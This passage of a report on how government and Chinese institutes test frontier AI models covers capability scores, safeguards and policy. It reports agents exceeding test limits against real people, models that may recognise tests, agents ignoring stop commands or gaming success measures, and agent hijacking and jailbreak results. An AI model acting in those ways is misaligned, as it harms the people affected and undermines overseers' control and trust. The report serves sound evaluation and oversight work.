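Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent: one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The Wilson formula assumes independent attempts, so it would give too narrow a range here.

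AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But some agents used it this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot fully explain their behaviour.

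The institute changed its practice in several ways:

- Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, and the institute is building finer controls on what agents can reach from its simulated networks.
- Monitoring will run during the test and be able to block an action, whereas in July the general security systems raised the alarm only afterwards.
- Additional checks will confirm that a task is correctly written and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.
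- Staff are going through past evaluations for similar behaviour that they may have missed, and AISI planned an outside review by METR.

These changes will make the tests safer, but they could also make them less realistic. An agent limited to a few permitted sites may do worse than it would for an attacker, who can give it the whole internet. AISI says it wants controls that preserve the realism its tests need. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

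### Models that recognize a test

AISI could not determine when the agents in the July incident understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in an exercise. Its early analysis gave "a mixed picture". The behaviour is much more worrying if the agents knew that the people were real, because an agent that thought the people were fictional may have been playing along with what looked like a game.

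A model that recognizes a test might also behave more carefully than it would with a customer, so a clean result would be weak evidence of how it behaves after release. Making the test more lifelike should help, but a containment failure does the most damage in a lifelike test with real internet access.

### Tests that become too easy

A test cannot rank models that all succeed on it, and AISI reached that point with the set of shorter hacking tasks it uses to track progress over time. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend, but AISI could not measure by how much, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed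 all six every time.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. The limit makes results comparable from year to year, but makes the models look weaker than they are. A government that wants to know the worst a model could do therefore needs a different figure from the one used to track trends, and could easily use the wrong one.

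Biology tests have the same problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that relates each question's difficulty to the test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a group of harder tasks still separated the models. Recent progress was concentrated among the tasks that should in theory matter most for real-world risk. This is a reason to report results on the hard tasks separately, since an average over all tasks would hide that progress.

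### Secret questions and secret rules

Scale withholds the DualChem questions to keep them out of models' training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are sensible and the marking is fair.

The White House's secrecy about its voluntary framework for cyber tests is harder to defend. An official said the framework was ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the White House did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders cannot judge whether passing means much without knowing the measures.

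### Whether voluntary testing is a formality

Neither AISI nor the US center can stop a release, so the developer decides what to do after a bad result. Scale AI argues that the US government depends too heavily on frontier developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own systems. Scale builds evaluations for governments and would benefit if they bought more, but the British government made a similar complaint when it founded its institute.

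Developers reply that the institutes have knowledge that companies lack. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* that the US center's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. This is plausible for weapons, where the government has classified knowledge, but less persuasive for ordinary software flaws, which a large company can look for itself.

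After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, De Zoete defended AISI's access in his letter to Parliament, arguing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, missing one model does limited damage if AISI sees others of similar ability. This reasoning holds for tracking general AI capabilities, but testing GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily reveal a flaw in the safeguards of Mythos 5.1.

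The flaws that AISI found and the companies acknowledged are better evidence than any of these statements. They show that outside testers with no legal power can find problems the developer's own staff missed. None of the replies mentions a company delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's results.

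## How Chinese institutions test models

China has no single national body that tests AI models. Members of CnAISDA and several institutions outside it test models under their own names. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs a regular testing program that issues certificates to companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) publish research on more extreme dangers, such as AI that copies itself or ignores its operators. Concordia AI, which is not a state body, tracks how risky each new generation of models is.

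### CAICT's benchmark and its certificates

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, reviewed three Chinese safety evaluations in the summer of 2025 and found that CAICT's was the most regularly updated. He thinks one reason is that CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance, which gets companies to take part.

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for its first assessments of 2026. It scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicize the results afterwards. Companies could register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building large models, among other things. It is unclear whether the ministry or the companies pay for the tests.

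CAICT issues certificates, but the British institute has no equivalent because it refuses to designate any system as safe. Companies have a good reason to register with CAICT because they can show the certificate to customers. But a tester that needs companies to register may hesitate to embarrass them. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

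In a July 2025 test of coding models, CAICT assessed 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. ChinAI's summary doesn't explain what separates one grade from the next, so it is hard to know how worried a user of a medium-risk model should be.

Readers can learn little about any one developer from the totals. Only six models fell outside the medium grade, so at least three of the nine Qwen models were in it, but DeepSeek could have made both high-risk models or neither. A company choosing a coding model cannot use the totals to avoid those two, and outsiders cannot check later whether the developers fixed them.

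CAICT published more findings in a research report in November 2025. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that about 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it. The rate tripled, but ChinAI's summary does not give the starting rate, so it is unclear how often the model produced harmful content.

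### How the benchmark's scope has changed

The original benchmark covered some of the risks of advanced AI that most worry researchers. Its topics included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The published results then became narrower. CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact, and its only other published results that year were on the security of coding models.

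On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, its largest revision so far. The first version tested content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. The new one adds three areas:

- **Frontier safety**, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Scenario safety**, for uses in industries such as energy, finance and transport.
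- **Agents** and the platforms that run them.

CAICT's first results under the new version covered AI agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This matters because an agent that avoids offensive language can still delete a user's files.

The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. Results from the June and July round are hard to find. Including loss of control in a benchmark shows that the ministry's think tank takes the risk seriously, but not how a particular model behaves.

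### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of the association, has published much more about catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI. The framework divides the dangers into four kinds: misuse by outsiders, loss of control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks, which arise when institutions fail to keep up with the technology.

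The framework uses two thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. By November 2026 the partners had written a second version, with specific red lines for hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

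The lab first applied these thresholds in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found no model over a red line. Concordia AI ran the report's biological and chemical tests. Staff from several of the lab's departments ran the rest, so the state-backed lab presumably paid for most of the work.

Version 1.5 followed in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, that were available before the end of January. It updates the tests in five of the original seven areas: hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not update the tests for biological and chemical weapons or for fraud by groups of agents.

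The lab tested hacking skills with capture-the-flag tasks, as the British institute does, and with a separate set of 32 simulated environments in which agents attempt whole attacks. In the capture-the-flag tasks, models quickly solved easy and moderately hard problems but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. In April, however, Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model than any the lab had tested, completed the British institute's 32-step attack.

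The persuasion tests in version 1.5 measured how far one AI model could shift another model's opinions. The lab also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced these shifts by up to 62%. Tests between models are much faster and cheaper than the British institute's experiments with thousands of people, so a lab could plausibly run them in the week before a release. But models may not react to arguments as people would, so the lab's results are not enough to determine how dangerous a persuasive chatbot is to voters.

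Liu and colleagues found that making 1% to 5% of the training data bad examples was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company that adapts a model with its own data could cause this problem by accident. Removing bad examples helped only a little.

The researchers also studied agents that save memories and build their own tools. Over time, some of these agents learned to reuse unsafe tools or to game the measure of success instead of doing the task. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. But the lab found that safety did not seem to decline in agents that talked to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

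The lab has also released DeepSafe, a testing toolkit that includes more than 25 data sets. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of its work, but they cannot repeat CAICT's anonymous ratings or foreign institutes' tests that use private questions. But published questions can end up in models' training data and inflate later scores.

### Toolkits from Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released a similar platform, FlagSafe, in May 2026. It worked with Peking University, several other universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The platform brings together research on attacking models, defending them and understanding their internal workings, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The brief announcement does not include test results or the name of a funder, though BAAI has government backing.

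*AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for testing models and making them safer, which researchers at Tsinghua University developed with Beihang University. The paper argues that the lack of a standard framework is holding the field back. BAAI and the lab in Shanghai have since each released their own toolkit, so a shared standard may be no closer. At the association's dialogue in July 2026, Andrew Yao described his separate work at Tsinghua on automating evaluations. That work could matter more if it lets testers examine a model in days, but the organizers published no figures.

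Universities outside the association also test models. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Fudan University in Shanghai, examined seven Chinese and American models that work with text, images or both.

### ForesightSafety Bench

Beijing-AISI did not become China's national institute, and may never have been a formal candidate, but it has since built one of the country's broadest sets of tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluations, including the Shanghai lab's, concentrate too much on known hazards. It divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower risks. Zeng Yi, the institute's director, is one of the lead researchers, and several of the others also work at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which does belong to the association. Beijing-AISI serves the city of Beijing, so public money presumably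 paid for much of the project.

The 20 areas form three layers. Seven cover basic safety, such as privacy, hate speech, illegal uses and the behaviour of agents. Five cover newer or larger dangers: robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last eight cover particular industries and uses, including healthcare, finance and government services.

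The researchers tested 22 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. They asked the questions directly and then repeated tests using five kinds of jailbreak, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The main measure was the share of attempts that produced unsafe behaviour.

Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families close behind. Jailbreaks changed the order considerably. Meta's Llama models seemed safe when asked directly, but their failure rates rose at least several-fold under jailbreaks. Claude's failure rates sometimes fell, perhaps because an obvious trick made the model more likely to refuse.

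Almost all the models did well on basic content and in the industry tests. They did much worse on agents, scientific research, robots, manipulation and existential risks. Some agents became so fixed on a goal that they ignored human commands to stop. Some models also gave out restricted scientific knowledge in response to ordinary research questions. Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to the age of the problems, since developers have had years to train models not to produce hate speech but much less time to work on agents that refuse to stop.

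They also found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimized for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version, and saw this as evidence that better reasoning can reduce safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, since DeepSeek may have put less effort into the safety of the specialized version.

A ranking across 20 areas also depends on the weight given to each area. A model that never insults anyone but helps with a pathogen could get the same overall score as one that does the reverse, though the first is far more dangerous. The scores for separate areas are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

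### Concordia AI's monitor

Concordia AI, the Beijing organization that helped write the Shanghai lab's framework, calls itself an independent social enterprise. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. It does not cover content control. The first report, summarized in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia AI said the platform was the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

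The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model refuses harmful requests and how honestly it behaves. Its Risk Index seems to combine the two, so that a capable model with weak safeguards scores worst. The summary does not include the formula.

Over the year before the first report, the highest index reached by any model rose 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure records the worst model so far, it can never fall, and a single careless developer can raise it. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, for which the summary reports no decline. The measure is therefore useful for judging the worst model available to an attacker, but of little use for judging the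 typical model.

Most of the increase probably came from gains in capability. Models that reason before answering scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. The best score on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Four models beat human experts at finding errors in biology protocols. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful questions in one biology set, and 35% refused fewer than a fifth.

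Concordia AI's 2026 findings are mixed. In May, the headline on its first-quarter report was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. A few weeks later, AI Safety in China announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Stronger models could explain a rise that large, since hacking ability increased sharply in the spring, but any new tests or formula in the second version could also account for some of it.

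Concordia AI differs less from the state's testers than its legal form suggests. It ran the weapons tests in the Shanghai lab's first report, and in November 2026 it published guidance on open-weight models with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM family. These partnerships give it influence that an outside critic would lack, but also reasons to stay on good terms with the organizations whose work it might have to criticize.

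### Content control and catastrophic risk

Chinese testers now at least nominally cover most of the catastrophic risks that British and American institutes study. They differ from those institutes in how much they publish.

| Tester | Backing | Catastrophic risks | Latest published results | Names models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Listed in the benchmark; few results | Agents on users' devices, early 2026 | Rarely |
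| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State | Hacking, weapons, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research | 13 models, February 2026 | Yes |
| BAAI (FlagSafe) | State | Unclear | None found | Not applicable |
| Beijing-AISI | City of Beijing | Loss of control, self-replication, dangerous science | 22 models, February 2026 | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | Platform update, August 2026 | Yes |

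A large share of the testing still concerns content. Content accounts for 30 of the 94 risks in ForesightSafety Bench, and CAICT treats even a model's private reasoning as a possible source of forbidden content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese authorities paid more attention to controlling content than to catastrophic misuse, and that Chinese developers treated safety largely as a matter of compliance.

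Beijing-AISI found that nearly all the models it tested were good at avoiding forbidden words and bad at refusing dangerous tasks, including American models that face no comparable regulation. Chinese regulators' focus on words may widen this gap in Chinese models, and CAICT's results on agents fit that explanation, but it cannot be the main cause of the gap everywhere.

Much of the Chinese evidence comes from question sets, which cannot measure uplift. Many of the questions come from public sets that American and European researchers wrote. The Shanghai lab's attack simulations go further than these question sets. Nothing in the published results suggests that Chinese testers use classified knowledge about weapons, though they may do so in secret.

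### Testing before release

The clearest published evidence concerns models already in use. The Shanghai lab chose from the models available when it ran its tests, and Concordia AI compares models by release date. CAICT could test an unreleased model that a company registers, but ChinAI's account of the 2026 round mentions no requirement to register a model or obtain a certificate before launch. Unannounced testing before release may also take place.

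Chinese rules require some assessments but leave most testing for extreme risks to developers. In an interview that ChinAI summarizes, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government".

The timing of tests matters more in China than in the United States because so many Chinese developers release open-weight models. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can fix or recall every copy. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards by further training, sometimes without meaning to. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower thresholds for concern and test their models against them before release.

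Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want a permanent national center to assess the risks of open-source models. They do not think such models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they also think China lacks good ways to assess these models or track where they spread. Such a center would be closer to the British institute than anything China has now, especially if developers had to wait for its assessment.

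No Chinese tester has publicly taken credit for delaying a model. The closest hint is a September 2026 headline in AI Safety in China about a "staged model release" of GLM-5.3, which suggests that Z.AI did not release everything at once. The headline does not link that decision to any outside test result, and Z.AI may have acted on its own tests, on advice from Concordia AI or for commercial reasons.

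Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both China and the United States between the people who know how to test models and the officials who can regulate them, who are often not the same people. CAICT is the Chinese tester best placed to close that gap, because it belongs to a ministry and companies already come to it for certificates. The ministry could make those certificates a condition of release without building a new institute, but it would first have to make CAICT test the frontier risks on its own list.

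## What American and British tests of Chinese models show

Foreign governments also test Chinese models, and they don't need the developer's permission once the weights (the model's parameters) are public. The US center, CAISI, says in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* that it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's own service. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

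A company may add filters to its hosted service that a downloaded copy lacks, and the center warned that tests of the service could give different results, especially on security. The center's findings apply to the model as a business or an attacker would run it on their own machines, and apply less reliably to Z.ai's app.

Chinese export controls could close this route for future models by stopping companies from publishing weights, but copies already on foreign servers would remain there. Testers might still use services that the companies offered abroad, though their results would be somewhat less detailed. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before its weights were due to be published, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their cyber tests.

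| Chinese model | Report published | How testers ran it | Main American comparisons | Tested besides ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloaded weights | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Probably downloaded weights | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Political content |
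| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | The center's own setup on cloud chips | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, cyber and biology safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (joint with Britain) | July 2026 | Hosted version | Leading American cyber models | Cyber safeguards |

### The first DeepSeek report

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The first came out on 30 September and tested DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, as Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

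V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, but the margins varied widely. In a table CAISI published later, V3.1 scored 89% on a broad knowledge test, where the best American model scored 90%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the scores were 40% and 73.5%.

DeepSeek did worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

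On political content, the center found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. According to Ticong, DeepSeek followed the party line in about 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

### From Kimi K2 to an eight-month lag

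The center's shorter December report on Kimi K2 Thinking found only a modest improvement over V3.1, although Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The center had expanded its question set by then, so these figures don't show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1. The center referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods and included no new figures on cost or hijacking.

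In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate uses item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The center converts ability into a score on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To get a lag, the center looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before V4 Pro.

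DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The center also gave equal weight to each of five subjects, so its overall estimate doesn't measure the lag in hacking alone. Mathematics, where V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders, counted just as much.

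### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

By the center's measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones and Mythos Preview reached 57%.

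GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though an automated system that kept devising new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the best-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the model to build an attack but mention no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

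Six days later the center and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, Britain's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not hinder either test.

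### Britain's estimate of four to seven months

That July, UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A month before the comparison was published, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had put the gap at five to seven months, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

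The British method is simpler than the American one. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, found the closed models with a similar average success rate, and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulation in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier for hacking. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months, and the published range fits GLM-5.2 better. The institute treated the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model may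 stall either from lacking a hacking skill or from being unable to keep a long plan going.

The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. An open model four months behind at hacking could be much further behind at biology, or ahead. The institute also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

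### Choosing the American rival

Cost results depend heavily on which models are compared. In the 2025 report, one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model. In 2026 the center compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The center said it had excluded American models that were clearly weaker on public tests or clearly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

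That rule is reasonable for a buyer who wants the best-value American model, but it also selects the one that makes DeepSeek look worst. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, because the two had similar hacking skills, and found that tasks both could reliably solve cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus. The two findings need not contradict each other, because the comparison models were chosen differently.

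The safeguard comparisons have a similar problem. In the GLM-5.2 report, the center tested the American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no added filter, because that is how people would encounter them. Some of the measured difference must come from comparing a closed product that has filters with an open model that has none added, regardless of where the models were made. An American open-weight model would have been a useful third case. The center included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 report, but its 2026 tests of hijacking and safeguards used only closed American models.

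### Security findings and trade policy

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, repeated the label. The center was more careful. It called its results preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, according to MeriTalk. But its duties include assessing international competition and the adoption of foreign AI, and its GLM-5.2 report lists Z.ai's revenue and stock market value beside the test results.

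The evidence of bias is stronger in what gets published than in the scores. The 2026 reports say that DeepSeek was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, results that propaganda would have left out. But the White House's halt on published assessments evidently did not cover those of Chinese models. The center released the Kimi K3 report after the one on GLM-5.2, and NIST lists a further item on GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August. The public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models in some detail, but sees American models mainly as columns in comparison tables.

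Private tests are easier to defend because they keep the questions out of training data. The center also says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, which would rule out cherry-picking benchmarks based on those results. But because PortBench is private, DeepSeek cannot check whether it is a fair test of programming.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Because users can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, the center acknowledges that its jailbreak tests give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse one. The difference between 94% and 8% would not matter to a determined attacker. It matters more for casual misuse and for companies that offer customers an unmodified model. In hijacking, the user is the victim and has no wish to remove the protection, so the 2025 hijacking result is probably the most useful security finding in these reports for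 an ordinary business.

Z.ai has at least acted as if release could not be undone. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Critics replied that such limits are hard to enforce on a model people can alter, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The company answered that small security teams and open-source programmers also need strong defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. That may be true, but a model that helps small teams find flaws will also help attackers.

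### Repeating the tests

Japan's institute has provided the best outside check so far by rerunning ExploitBench. On 30 October 2026 it reported a score of 21.0% for GLM-5.2, almost the same as the US center's 21.4%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The joint report on Kimi K3 listed GLM-5.2 at 24%, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little.

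The Japanese testers' first run badly underestimated GLM-5.3, giving it 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. They found in the logs that the model had never submitted an attack for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings, mostly concerning whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. A foreign institute working without the developer's help can easily make this kind of mistake, and a less careful one might have published the first score.

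The corrected score is close to the 8.70 Z.ai claimed. The US center's figure was higher, at about 9.8, but the center took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. As percentages, the Japanese and American results are 52% and 61%, on either side of the 57% the center had measured for Mythos Preview. On this one test, an open-weight model seems to have roughly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. The Japanese institute cautions that the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training, and that the test leaves out the browser's other defences.

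The American and British institutes used largely different tasks, and both also found that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6. The findings on hijacking and biology are harder to check because the center keeps those tests private. Beijing-AISI, by contrast, found DeepSeek's models close behind Claude on overall safety, but it used different questions and mostly asked about other risks.

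## Guidance on measurement and incidents outside China

Institutes write guidance on what testers should check and report, partly to prevent mistakes like the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3. They also advise developers on what to do when an agent escapes during a test and how to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, but some of NIST's voluntary texts have become conditions for selling to the US government.

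### How a draft gains force

NIST normally publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone for some weeks and then issues a final text. When the US center sought comments on a draft guide to benchmarks in early 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, joined 17 other civil society organizations in asking it to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement. They also asked for benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, whereas the center currently focuses on hacking and weapons.

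Final guidance becomes binding only when a contract or rule requires companies to follow it. Federal purchasing rules require contractors to apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Some purchases also require SP 800-161, on supply chain security. The rules could later require SP 800-239, a draft on securing AI data centers that was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Developers that want federal customers may then have little choice but to follow it, even though the document itself is voluntary.

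International standards are another route, and a country that brings a usable draft to a standards body has an advantage over one that only raises objections. NIST's Zero Drafts pilot program is meant to speed up standard-setting by getting comments on a text early. The first draft contains templates for documenting data sets and models. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* gives 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments.

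### Misuse and benchmarks

The center's main text on misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It advises developers to consider possible misuse before building a model, protect the model from theft, test it, delay its release until the risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterward. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025.

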